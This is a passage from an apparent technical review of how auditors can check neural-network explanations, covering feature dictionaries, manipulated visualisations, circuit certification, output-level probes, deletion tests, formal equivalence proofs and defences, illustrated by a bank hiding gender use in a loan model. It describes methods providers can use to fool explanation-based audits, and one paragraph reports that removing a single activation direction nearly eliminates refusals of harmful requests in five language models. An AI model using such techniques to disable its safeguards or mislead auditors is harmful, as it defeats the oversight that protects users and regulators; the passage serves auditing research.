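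Coordinates also matter for *features*, the directions that researchers associate with concepts. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that represents each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained such dictionaries on one copy of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and applied them to copies trained separately from other random starting weights. The dictionaries reconstructed the activations of those copies worse than predicting the average would have. After a single rotation, fitted to one batch of activations, they worked almost as well as on the original copy. Separately trained models are only approximately equivalent, and nobody has yet repeated the test on models with 10 billion parameters or more. But the result is a practical reason for auditors to test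 a feature dictionary on the submitted model's own activations before relying on the dictionary's labels.

### Pictures of what a neuron detects

Feature visualisation has a problem even without a change of coordinates. Its pictures look unlike any photograph, so two networks that are equivalent on the data can respond quite differently to them.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered Inception-V1, an image classifier, so that they could choose what the visualisations of its final units showed, such as the Mona Lisa. They did this by adding a component that distinguished photographs from the artificial pictures generated for visualisation with 99.49 per cent accuracy. Classification accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a second technique, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical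 without changing the network's classification accuracy.

They also proved that visualisations guarantee no better prediction of a unit's output than a simple guess, even in networks that nobody has altered to mislead. Suppose an auditor knows a unit's highest and lowest outputs and the inputs that produce them. For any other input, the auditor can guess the midpoint of those two outputs and be wrong by at most half the range. The theorem states that no way of interpreting the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general.

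A unit with a single input x between 0 and 1 shows why. It could compute x or 0.1x + 9 · ReLU(x − 0.9). Both functions have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualisations are identical. At x = 0.8, the first equals 0.8 and the second 0.08, so the auditor cannot tell from the visualisations whether the output there is closer to the maximum or the minimum, even though both functions always increase. Knowing in advance that the function is linear in one input would be enough, but nobody knows anything that strong about a neuron in a large network. The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that visualisations usually mislead.

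Geirhos and colleagues propose a check on how well feature visualisations work in practice. If a visualisation shows what a network responds to in cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats. They measure the similarity of the activations layer by layer, on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 the similarity between photographs of the same class. In an ordinary Inception-V1, the visualisations scored close to 0 in the first two-thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

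Failing the check is evidence against a visualisation, but passing it does not prove the visualisation trustworthy. The researchers ran the check on the final units because each stands for a known class. A neuron earlier in the network has no such label, so an auditor would first have to establish which photographs to compare. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim about it, and consider them unreliable for third-party audits. They also suggest looking at the real images that activate a neuron most strongly, but later work, including *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2024), found that these images can mislead too.

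### One network, many circuits

A circuit can provide better evidence than a picture, because researchers test it by removing or replacing parts of the network. But several circuits can pass the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines a network with two hidden layers of three units that computes XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that the researchers could try every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed.

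They then looked for a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that matched the activity of each unit. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average. For example, one can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of units whose responses to interventions matched one of the algorithms. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether, so a perfect score on this causal test did not identify a single explanation.

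Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Networks that computed several functions at once had fewer explanations, but the number stopped falling significantly beyond four functions. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

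These networks are tiny compared with language models, where nobody can list every circuit, and the researchers accept that their results may not apply to larger models. They add that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in those models should show why. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one possible explanation. A stricter rule would require a causal justification for every part that a circuit leaves out. One could also accept several explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps to control it.

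That may satisfy an engineer, but an auditor has to consider who chose the circuit. A provider who finds 85 perfect circuits can submit the most reassuring one. Even if the bank's circuit reproduces every decision without using the gender column, the full network may still use that column. To check, the auditor would have to intervene on the parts outside the circuit as well.

### Certifying a circuit by experiment

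A claim is easier to check if it does not name a unique circuit. He and colleagues test claims such as "some set of at most three components carries the answer", which can be true even if several sets carry it. Each intervention replaces a set's values with those from another input and succeeds if the answer changes to match.

They first applied this to the thirty networks mentioned earlier, which read a sequence of zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones so far is odd. Each network has only six hidden units, so they could test every set of units exactly. Although all thirty networks were perfectly accurate, the smallest set that worked in more than 90 per cent of interventions ranged from two to four units. Among language models, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to work out who receives an object in a sentence, while five models with the same architecture but different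 training each needed two.

Larger models have too many possible inputs to test them all, so the auditor needs to know how many interventions are enough. The minimum average number for a certain claim is

log(1/α) / D*

where α is the accepted risk of certifying a false claim. D* measures how much one intervention reveals, on average, about the difference between the actual network and the most similar network for which the claim would be false. If the available experiments cannot distinguish these two networks, D* is zero and no number of trials will suffice.

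Suppose a claim requires a set of heads to work in more than 90 per cent of interventions, and the auditor accepts a 5 per cent risk of error. If the set's true success rate is 95 per cent, the formula gives a minimum of about 180 interventions. If the true rate is 92 per cent, the minimum is about 1,260. Near the 90 per cent threshold, halving the distance to it roughly quadruples the minimum. The researchers' own tests of circuits used between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum.

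They then audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks, which were identifying the recipient in a sentence, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. Before each audit, they recorded the claim and how many interventions they expected it to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, and the number fell within the predicted range for 89 per cent of them. Showing that no smaller set works takes many more interventions, because it requires testing all of the smaller sets. Ruling out every head individually took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000.

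The same procedure worked for a safety mechanism. The researchers studied five models that refused most harmful requests. Using 120 to 200 interventions per model, they certified that refusal depended on a single direction in the main activation vector. When they removed this direction, the models refused at most 1.4 per cent of harmful requests, down from between 65 and 91 per cent.

Measuring a circuit's success rate on a fixed batch of prompts is less reliable. He and colleagues tested this common practice on claims that were false by half a percentage point. It accepted such claims 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts, and still 16 per cent of the time with 2,000. An auditor given a circuit with a single success rate should therefore ask how many sets the provider tried and how close the result is to the threshold.

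A certificate of this kind applies to only one network, one type of prompt and one type of intervention. Rotating the main vector would not affect the claims about heads, because the intervention replaces a head's whole output. Splitting heads into copies, however, could increase the number of heads needed. The certificate also doesn't show what the heads do with the information they carry.

### What equivalent networks have in common

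If circuits differ between networks that behave alike, researchers can look for something that stays the same. The shape of the activations alone is a poor candidate. Braun and colleagues studied two-layer networks with no nonlinear operations and found that the internal activations could take almost any form, including the outline of an elephant, without affecting the output. The training data determined the pattern of similarities between activations for different inputs only in special cases, such as networks with the smallest possible weights. Networks robust to noise in their weights also had to use activations suited to the task.

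*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives a more positive result for a network's final layer. Under certain conditions, the activations of two models with the same behaviour differ only by an invertible linear map and a constant shift. Comparisons that ignore these differences can therefore detect similarities that a coordinate-by-coordinate comparison would miss.

Schiffman looks for an *algorithmic core*, a small subspace that is enough to perform a task and without which performance collapses. The method combines the activations with the output's sensitivity to them. Rotating the main vector rotates both together and leaves their combination the same, so the method finds the same core in new coordinates.

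The first test used three small transformers that had learned to predict a random process with four states. Their weights had almost nothing in common. Each had a core with three dimensions out of 64, and the cores lay at angles of 75 to 90 degrees to one another. The activity in one core still predicted the activity in another almost perfectly, with correlations near 0.99. Schiffman also fitted a matrix to the way each core changed from one step to the next. The matrices had nearly the same eigenvalues, which describe how a system develops and do not depend on the choice of coordinates. These eigenvalues also closely matched those of the random process.

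In six language models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters, a single direction controlled whether a verb was singular or plural. After the words "The key next to the cabinets", reversing this core in one model lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Positions along the direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families. For the task of identifying a recipient, Schiffman needed cores at two positions in the sentence, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total. Removing them reduced performance towards chance, but not always all the way.

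The size of a core can vary for the same task. In networks that had learned to add numbers and keep the remainder, the core grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions during further training, although the number of dimensions sufficient for the task remained stable. Schiffman also notes that the method requires a precise hypothesis about the task from the start, and that it is unclear which properties to compare for complex tasks. An auditor who searches for common cores may miss a mechanism that a provider has hidden in one model, because other models do not share it.

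*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* compares two networks without first working out their algorithms. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Since nobody can list all such networks, the method creates variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit. It then checks whether a variant's activations are closer to those of another variant of the same model or to those of a variant of the other model. The score ranges from 0, when this comparison always distinguishes the two models, to 1, when it cannot distinguish them.

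The researchers tested the score on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The four algorithms that sorted the list averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the two that counted. On the task of identifying a recipient, the average score between the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

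Two pairs of models from different families had higher scores than expected, and the researchers could only suggest a possible reason. The method also requires a known circuit for each model to determine which parts can be altered safely. If a provider supplied the wrong circuit, the variants might no longer implement the original algorithm, so an auditor would have to verify the circuit before using the score. A high score would then support the claim that a submitted model works like a reference model, but the auditor would still need a separate explanation of the reference model.

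## Checking an explanation against the model's outputs

A bank that says gender plays no part in its decisions is making a claim about its model's outputs, whatever kind of explanation it gives. An auditor can test this claim by choosing inputs and comparing the outputs. This *output-level check* gives the same result for any two exactly equivalent networks, so a provider cannot influence it by moving a threshold or rotating the activations, although it can still fail in other ways.

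### Switching the disputed feature

The simplest check is to take a real applicant's record, change only the gender and compare the two scores. In the loan example of Anders and colleagues, the bank changed the weights on gender, income and tax from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000). Switching gender from −1 to 1 raises the score by 2 · 0.9 = 1.8 in both the original and the changed model. For a woman with an income of 1, this raises the chance of approval from 31 to 73 per cent, although gender's share of the attribution in the changed model is only about 0.1 per cent.

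Switching the gender input also reveals that the version of the model with a zero gradient for gender still uses gender, because the switch moves the input from one flat stretch of the score to the other.

Testing each applicant takes one extra query, so an auditor can easily test thousands and is more likely to notice if the model uses gender only for some people. The auditor should look at the largest changes as well as the average, since a model that adds 1.8 to the scores of half the women and subtracts 1.8 from the scores of the other half has an average effect of zero. Scores are also more useful than decisions, because a small effect changes the decision only for applicants close to the threshold.

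If switching an applicant's gender doesn't change the score, this shows only that the model ignores the gender column. If the bank moves the weight from gender to the title Mr or Ms, the auditor has to switch both columns together to see an effect. Other proxies are harder to switch. Suppose a model subtracts 1.8 from the score of everyone in a certain occupation, and 60 per cent of female applicants work in it but only 10 per cent of male applicants do. Women then score 0.9 less than men on average, although switching gender changes nobody's score. Comparing the average scores of real men and women would reveal this gap, but a gap can also come from differences in income or debts.

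Switching only one of several related columns also creates a record that no real applicant has, such as a man with the title Ms. A model may treat such records differently from real ones, as some models do with the queries that LIME and SHAP generate. If there are enough records, the auditor can instead compare real men and women who are alike in every other respect.

### Probing off the data

Switching the gender in a record has the same effect on the score in the original and rewritten loan models. To tell the models apart, the auditor has to test records in which income and tax don't have their usual relationship. The table shows how much the score changes when the auditor alters the record of a man with an income of 1 and tax of 0.4.

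| Change to the record | Original model | Rewritten model |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from 1 to −1 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Tax up by 0.01 | 0 | −10 |
| Income up by 0.01 | +0.001 | +4.001 |
| Income up by 0.01 and tax up by 0.004 | +0.001 | +0.001 |

The last change is realistic because it keeps tax at 40 per cent of income, and the models give the same output for it. Raising tax alone by 0.01 lowers the rewritten model's score from 1 to −9 and the chance of approval from 73 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. The large attributions to income and tax therefore describe how the rewritten model responds to records that no real applicant has.

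This result shows that the bank cannot use the small share for gender as evidence about real applicants. It also shows that this man could lose his loan because of a typing error of 0.01 in the tax column. The result does not prove that anybody manipulated the model, because a network that nobody manipulated may react in the same way.

A single probe takes one query, but the auditor has to know which relationship between columns to break. A form with 50 columns has 1,225 pairs of columns and 19,600 groups of three. Real records can narrow the search, since a combination that hardly varies among applicants, like 0.4 · income − tax, is an obvious candidate. The auditor should also try steps of several sizes, because a model's output may stay nearly constant close to the real data and change sharply further away.

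### Removing the highest-ranked features

Testing features one by one is impractical for a heatmap with thousands of pixels. A *deletion curve* tests the whole ranking instead. The auditor replaces the highest-ranked feature with a neutral value, then the next, and records the score after each step. Sarpong and Commey explain that if the ranking is good, the score should fall faster than when features are replaced in random order. The test requires no human judgement of which features ought to matter, and it takes one query per step. Heo and colleagues used this kind of test to show that a manipulated heatmap highlighted unimportant pixels.

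In the loan example, however, the deletion test supports the misleading explanation. Suppose the neutral values are those of an average applicant, with 0 for gender, 0.5 for income and 0.2 for tax. The rewritten model's attribution ranks income first for the man in the table. Replacing his income lowers his score from 1 to −199.05, whereas replacing his gender would lower it only to 0.1. The curve therefore seems to confirm that income matters far more. But replacing income alone creates an off-data input, a man with an income of 0.5 who pays 0.4 in tax, and the attribution and the deletion test both depend on the model's outputs for such inputs. If the auditor replaces income and tax together, the score falls only to 0.95, and replacing gender then lowers it by 0.9.

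Unrealistic inputs also distort the test on images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of a standard classifier fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still contained enough information to classify most of the photographs, and the first classifier lost accuracy mainly because it had not been trained on altered images.

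Hooker and colleagues' remedy is *ROAR* (remove and retrain). They remove the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train new networks from scratch and measure how much accuracy falls. They tested the method on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which were informative, using a ranking that put those 4 last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until the 12 uninformative features were gone. On photographs, the rankings from plain gradients and Integrated Gradients were no better than random ones.

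Retraining takes a lot of computation; the study trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets. It also replaces the model under audit, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) object that the retrained model is no longer the one anybody wanted to explain. ROAR measures whether the removed features contained information that the others lack. If a form records both gender and title, removing gender doesn't make a new network less accurate, because it can use title instead, even if the bank's model relies on gender alone.

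An auditor can bring the test closer to the bank's model by training the new networks on the bank's decisions instead of the correct answers. If the loan model approves every score above zero, it approves all men and refuses all women. A new network trained without income and tax could still copy every decision. If men and women have similar incomes, a network trained without gender could do no better than chance. This difference would expose the misleading attribution, but duplicate columns would still be a problem.

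The choice of neutral value can determine which explanation scores best. Take the score 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 3). Replacing a feature with zero lowers the score by 2 for x₁ and by 3 for x₂, which favors gradient times input, since it ranks x₂ first. Adding the same small amount of noise to either feature changes the score twice as much when the feature is x₁, which favors the plain gradient, since it ranks x₁ first. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved this pattern for weighted sums in general. They also compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image network and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement. None of the usual replacements both removed the information and kept the images realistic.

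ROAR is itself biased towards smooth heatmaps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heatmaps without using the model, so the blurring could not add any information about it. Blurring still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because it makes ROAR remove whole patches of an image. Networks retrained on photographs of birds reached 71 per cent accuracy when half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28 per cent when one random rectangle of the same size was removed.

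A provider can also build a model to score well on the test. Hsia and colleagues measured how much a model's confidence dropped when the words highlighted by an explanation were removed. They then built text models that detected when words were missing and answered those texts differently. For film reviews, this raised one explanation method's score from 0.18 to 0.89, while the predictions and explanations for complete reviews stayed the same. Randomly highlighted words scored 0.65, more than the 0.38 that the best method scored on an ordinary model.

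Results from deletion tests are therefore weak evidence when the provider supplies them. According to *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024), these tests have at least three settings that someone must choose. The auditor should choose them before seeing any results, and should also group related features and include a random ranking for comparison.

### Comparing two versions with random queries

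An auditor sometimes has two versions of a model, such as one a regulator approved last year and a new one the bank describes as the same model rewritten for speed. The obvious check is to give both the same inputs and compare their outputs.

Suppose that the versions differ on a share p of all inputs. One random query misses the difference with probability 1 − p, and n independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a difference, the auditor needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means

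n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the auditor needs 299 queries. For smaller p, the number is roughly 3/p, or about 3,000 queries if the versions differ on 0.1 per cent of inputs and 3 million if they differ on one input in a million. If 299 queries show no difference, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the versions differ on less than 1 per cent of inputs, but not that they are equivalent.

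The percentage applies only to the population from which the auditor draws the queries. The original and rewritten loan models agree on every real applicant, so even a million real records would show no difference between them. If the auditor chose income and tax independently, a single query would almost certainly show one. It therefore makes sense to compare the models separately on real and artificial records.

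A general sample can miss differences that affect few people. Suppose a minority makes up 1 per cent of applicants, and the new version treats 10 per cent of that minority differently. The versions then differ on 0.1 per cent of all applicants, and the auditor needs 2,995 random queries. Drawing only from the minority reduces this to 29, so an auditor worried about a particular group should sample it separately.

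A deliberate difference can be far rarer. If a model changes its answer only for one exact combination of 20 yes-or-no entries, a random record has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of matching it, and a tester would need about 3.1 million random queries for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. With 50 such entries, the tester would need more than 3,000 trillion, so random queries cannot realistically rule out such a trigger.

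### Proving that two networks agree

Formal verification replaces sampling with a proof that covers every input in a chosen region. The auditor needs the weights of both networks and must choose a definition of agreement. Two networks are *ε-equivalent* on a region if their outputs always differ by less than ε there, and *top-1 equivalent* if they always predict the same class there.

Both properties are hard to prove. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that finding an input on which two ReLU networks differ by at least ε is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed input by running both networks, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time for every pair. Each ReLU either passes its signal on or blocks it, so 300 of them have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, and verification programs have to rule out huge numbers of these at once.

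They do this by calculating bounds. Suppose that one network computes x, the other computes 1.01x, and x lies between −1 and 1. If a program bounds each output separately, it gets ranges of −1 to 1 and −1.01 to 1.01, which prove only that the outputs differ by at most 2.01. If it bounds the difference, 0.01x, directly, it gets a bound of 0.01. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea layer by layer in a program called VeryDiff. The paper compares networks with smaller versions made by *pruning*, which removes weights. For networks that read handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved 352 claims of ε-equivalence, twice as many as the best general verifier. For networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, it proved 150, compared with 121.

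Proofs that two classifiers always choose the same class usually cover only small regions, such as slightly altered versions of one image. The claim is normally false over larger regions, because pruning changes some decisions. Teuber and colleagues therefore also prove a weaker claim, that the second network chooses the same class whenever the first is confident enough. On classifiers for particle physics, their verifier, VeryDiff, proved 77 such claims, while the general verifier proved 18. The method works best when the two networks have similar weights, so if a provider has shuffled the units, the auditor should first put them back in matching order.

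The kind of equivalence also determines what the proof implies for an explanation. Suppose a second network adds a zigzag to the loan score, with a height of 0.001 and slopes of 1 and −1 along income. The score never changes by more than 0.001, so a proof of equivalence with ε = 0.002 succeeds. Yet the gradient for income is now 1.1 or −0.9 instead of 0.1. The auditor can therefore transfer a gradient explanation from one network to the other after a proof of exact equivalence, but not after a proof of ε-equivalence.

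*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes the requirement in a different way. A single rare input can defeat a worst-case proof, so the certificate requires only that the outputs be close on a given share of a region. This is useful to an engineer who wants to compress a network and can tolerate a few deviations, but less useful against a provider who chooses where the deviations occur. The definition also measures the share by volume, and all real applicants in the loan example lie on a line with no area in the plot of income against tax. Two models could agree on 99.9 per cent of that area and still disagree about every real applicant. Li and colleagues tested the method on aircraft networks, handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

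Much larger networks can be checked for equivalence if both versions use the same weights and differ only in how the software carries out the calculation. In *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026) compare two widely used programs for running language models. Their system, Emerge, matches the steps of the two calculations and looks for rules that turn one into the other. It found complete matches for five families of models and took just under six minutes for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters.

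Emerge proved 64 of the 86 rules it used to get these results and only tested the other 22 on random inputs, mainly because they involved operations whose inner workings it could not analyse. It also examines only the parts of a program that the inputs activate. It detected 10 of 13 known errors, and two of the three it missed were in branches that none of the inputs had triggered. A provider could hide a deliberate change in such a branch.

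An auditor who wants to use formal verification can build on existing programs and file formats. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition whose organisers ran all the programs on the same hardware, with standard file formats for networks and for the claims to prove. A regulator could require providers to submit networks in such a format. A proof covering all permitted inputs may then be realistic for a small loan model with a few columns. Nobody has shown how to prove that two differently trained versions of a large language model agree on all inputs.

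### Two popular checks that can miss a rewrite

Providers sometimes support an explanation method by saying that it passed the "sanity checks" in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The best-known check replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares the heatmaps before and after. A heatmap that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the network has learned. Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and its heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no network.

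An auditor has good reason to reject a method that fails the weight-randomisation test, but a method that passes can still be vulnerable to rewriting. The test checks whether the explanation changes when randomising the weights destroys the network's function. The auditor also needs to know whether the explanation stays the same when a rewrite preserves the outputs. A method that returned new random numbers every time would pass the randomisation test, even though its explanations would change after a rewrite. Grad-CAM also passes, yet Heo and colleagues changed its heatmaps on most images in nearly all their experiments.

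The result can also depend on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the test with images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both pass this version. How closely two heatmaps match can also depend on whether the comparison includes the signs of their values. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in the Integrated Gradients heatmap after randomising several parts of the network, but with signs included, the correlation between the original and new heatmaps had dropped to zero almost as soon as randomisation began.

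The other common argument for trusting an explanation is that different explanation methods agree on it. Their agreement would be strong evidence if the methods made independent errors, but a manipulation aimed at one method can also change the explanations that others produce, as happened in some of Heo and colleagues' experiments. They suggest this is partly because many methods use gradients in some form.

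Explanation methods often disagree about models that nobody has manipulated, so disagreement does not prove manipulation. Methods can also agree on a misleading explanation, as in the rewritten loan model, where the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients all make gender look negligible. The auditor would learn more by switching one applicant's gender and comparing the outputs than by adding a fourth method of the same kind.

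## Choosing explanation methods that resist rewriting

Switching a feature and comparing the scores answers one question at a time. A bank that must give every refused applicant a reason will usually want an attribution as well, so the choice of attribution method matters. Canonisation undoes some exact rewrites before LRP runs, and conditional Shapley values don't depend on a model's behaviour on unrealistic records. Other defences change how the explanation uses the gradient, how the provider trains the network, or what kind of model the provider may submit.

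### Keeping the part of the gradient that lies along the data

If two models give the same outputs on realistic inputs, their gradients at those inputs can differ only in directions that make the input unrealistic. Anders and colleagues therefore project the gradient onto the directions that keep the input realistic, which gives the same result for both models.

In their loan example, 0.4 · income − tax is zero for every real applicant, so the direction to discard is n = (0, 0.4, −1). The projected gradient is

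w − (w·n / n·n) · n

where w is the gradient and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Here n·n is 1.16, while w·n is 0.04 for the original weights and 1160.04 for the rewritten ones.

| | Gender | Income | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gradient | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Part removed | 0 | 0.014 | −0.034 |
| **Projected gradient** | **0.9** | **0.086** | **0.034** |
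| Rewritten gradient | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 |
| Part removed | 0 | 400.014 | −1000.034 |
| **Projected gradient** | **0.9** | **0.086** | **0.034** |

Gender's share is now 88 per cent in both models. The split between income and tax means less, because it depends on the units. For a man with an income of 1 and tax of 0.4, multiplying the projected gradient by the input attributes 0.086 to income and 0.014 to tax. If the bank recorded tax in units a tenth as large, the same procedure would attribute 0.006 to income and 0.094 to tax, but still 0.9 to gender.

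Real data rarely come with a formula like 0.4 · income − tax, so the auditor has to estimate the realistic directions. For images of handwritten digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface to the training images closest to the one in question. This failed for the small colour photographs of CIFAR10, because even the closest images were not slight variations of one another. For CIFAR10 they instead trained autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and rebuild it, and kept the directions in which the rebuilt image changed most as the code varied. That took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe estimating the directions for larger photographs, such as those in ImageNet, as computationally demanding and challenging.

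They also retrained a clothing classifier to manipulate the projected heatmaps. These were considerably harder to manipulate than ordinary heatmaps, even when the retraining put more than twice as much weight on the false explanation. This fits the theory, since a provider who keeps the outputs the same has little control over the slopes along the data.

However, the method has a weakness with yes-or-no columns such as gender, which have no values in between. If an auditor estimates the realistic directions from a man's nearest neighbours and they are all men, gender does not vary among them, so the projection removes gender from the explanation even when the model openly discriminates by it. The loan calculation avoids this only because it treats gender as a direction in which the data vary.

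### Averaging over nearby inputs

Smoothing replaces the gradient at one point with an average over its surroundings. SmoothGrad typically uses 10 to 50 noisy copies of the input for this. Dombrowski and colleagues get a similar effect in a single pass by replacing each ReLU, for the explanation only, with the rounded curve

(1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz))

which approaches a ReLU as β grows. They proved that between two inputs with the same score, the direction of the gradient changes by at most β · C · d. Here d is the distance between the inputs along the surface of equal score, and C depends on the network's weights. A smaller β therefore limits what someone can achieve by altering an image. When they attacked the smoothed explanations directly, both kinds of smoothing held up substantially better than the plain methods.

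The bound gives much weaker protection against rewriting, because the provider chooses the weights and so influences C. In the rewritten loan model, the score is a weighted sum, so its gradient is (0.9, 400.1, −1000) everywhere, and averaging over any number of neighbours doesn't change it.

The next table shows gender's share of the attribution under each defence, for three ways of hiding gender that appeared earlier. SmoothGrad uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Only the third way includes a title column, which is coded like gender.

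| How the bank hides gender | Gradient | Projected gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 90% | 88% | 90% |
| Huge opposing weights on income and tax | 0.06% | 88% | 0.06% |
| Weight moved from gender to title | 0% | 44% | 0% |
| Score made flat around both values of gender | 0% | 0% | 74% |

In the third row, projection splits the 0.9 equally between gender and title. In the last row, the noise moves a man's recorded gender onto the steep stretch between −0.5 and 0.5 in about 16 per cent of the copies, enough to expose the effect. With a standard deviation of 0.1, this would almost never happen. An auditor could smooth first and then project, which would leave gender with at least 44 per cent in every row. A provider who expected this could look for another way to hide the effect.

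The evidence from trained networks is mixed. Heo and colleagues retrained the image classifier VGG19 until its SmoothGrad heatmaps looked convincingly false, which lowered its top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses) by about 10 points. Their other manipulations lowered it by about 1 point. An auditor who knew what accuracy to expect would notice a 10-point drop. But this was one experiment on one network, and the retraining targeted the plain gradient, so a provider who targeted SmoothGrad might lose less accuracy.

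A later test casts doubt on whether this kind of retraining generally lowers accuracy by 10 points. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) used it on smaller networks to push the gradient into the top left corner of every image, and accuracy was the same as after ordinary training. The manipulation also made SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM uninterpretable, although it targeted neither. The tasks were easier than ImageNet, which may have made it easier for the networks to stay accurate while their gradients were manipulated.

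### Training for stable explanations

A provider can also train the network so that its gradient varies less from one input to the next. In *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021) start from each training image and take steps along the direction of its explanation. They then step sideways from each of these points and train the network to give the same output as before the sideways step. If the output changes only along one direction, the gradient has to keep pointing in that direction.

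They compared this training with the rounded units of Dombrowski and colleagues. They altered images to change the explanation, then measured the rank correlation between the explanations before and after. Under their strongest untargeted manipulation of clothing images, the correlation was 0.69 with the training and 0.54 with rounded units alone. Accuracy was 87.0 per cent at this setting, compared with 88.4 per cent at the mildest one. On handwritten digits the correlations were 0.78 and 0.71, and accuracy hardly changed. The training helped in nearly every comparison, but the ranking can still change substantially at a correlation of 0.69.

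All these tests altered the input, but whoever trains a network for stability can also rewrite it, as Heo and colleagues demonstrated. They first put a ResNet50 through adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images altered to cause errors. Then they moved its Grad-CAM heatmaps to the frame of the picture while continuing the adversarial training. Accuracy on ordinary and altered images held steady, and the heatmaps were false. A newer method in this line, *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026), uses LIME to find unstable or irrelevant features and suppresses them during training, citing findings that robust models tend to have more stable explanations. The ResNet50 experiment is a reason not to accept proof of robust training as evidence about the explanation.

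Selecting for stability can also lead to the wrong method. Sengupta and colleagues measured how explanations responded to harmless noise, duplicated information and small model updates, using brain recordings, motion sensors, electricity demand and photographs. Methods based on gradients and Shapley values were often unstable, while measures of statistical dependence, such as mutual information, were more reliable. But mutual information describes a whole dataset, so it cannot explain an individual decision, such as why a bank refused one applicant a loan.

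### Models that are explainable by construction

The provider could instead submit a model whose explanation is part of its computation. The simplest is a weighted sum with few features, where each weight times its feature is an exact contribution. Being a weighted sum is not enough by itself, since the rewritten loan model is one too. The limit on the number of features does the work. All weights that give real applicants their original scores have the form

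(0.9, 0.1 + 0.4t, −t)

for some number t. Only two of these have no more than two non-zero entries, namely (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.25), and both show gender at 0.9. If the form has a title column, the bank could still use title instead of gender, but a reader of a two-line model would probably ask why title is there. An occupation code that partly reveals gender is easier to overlook.

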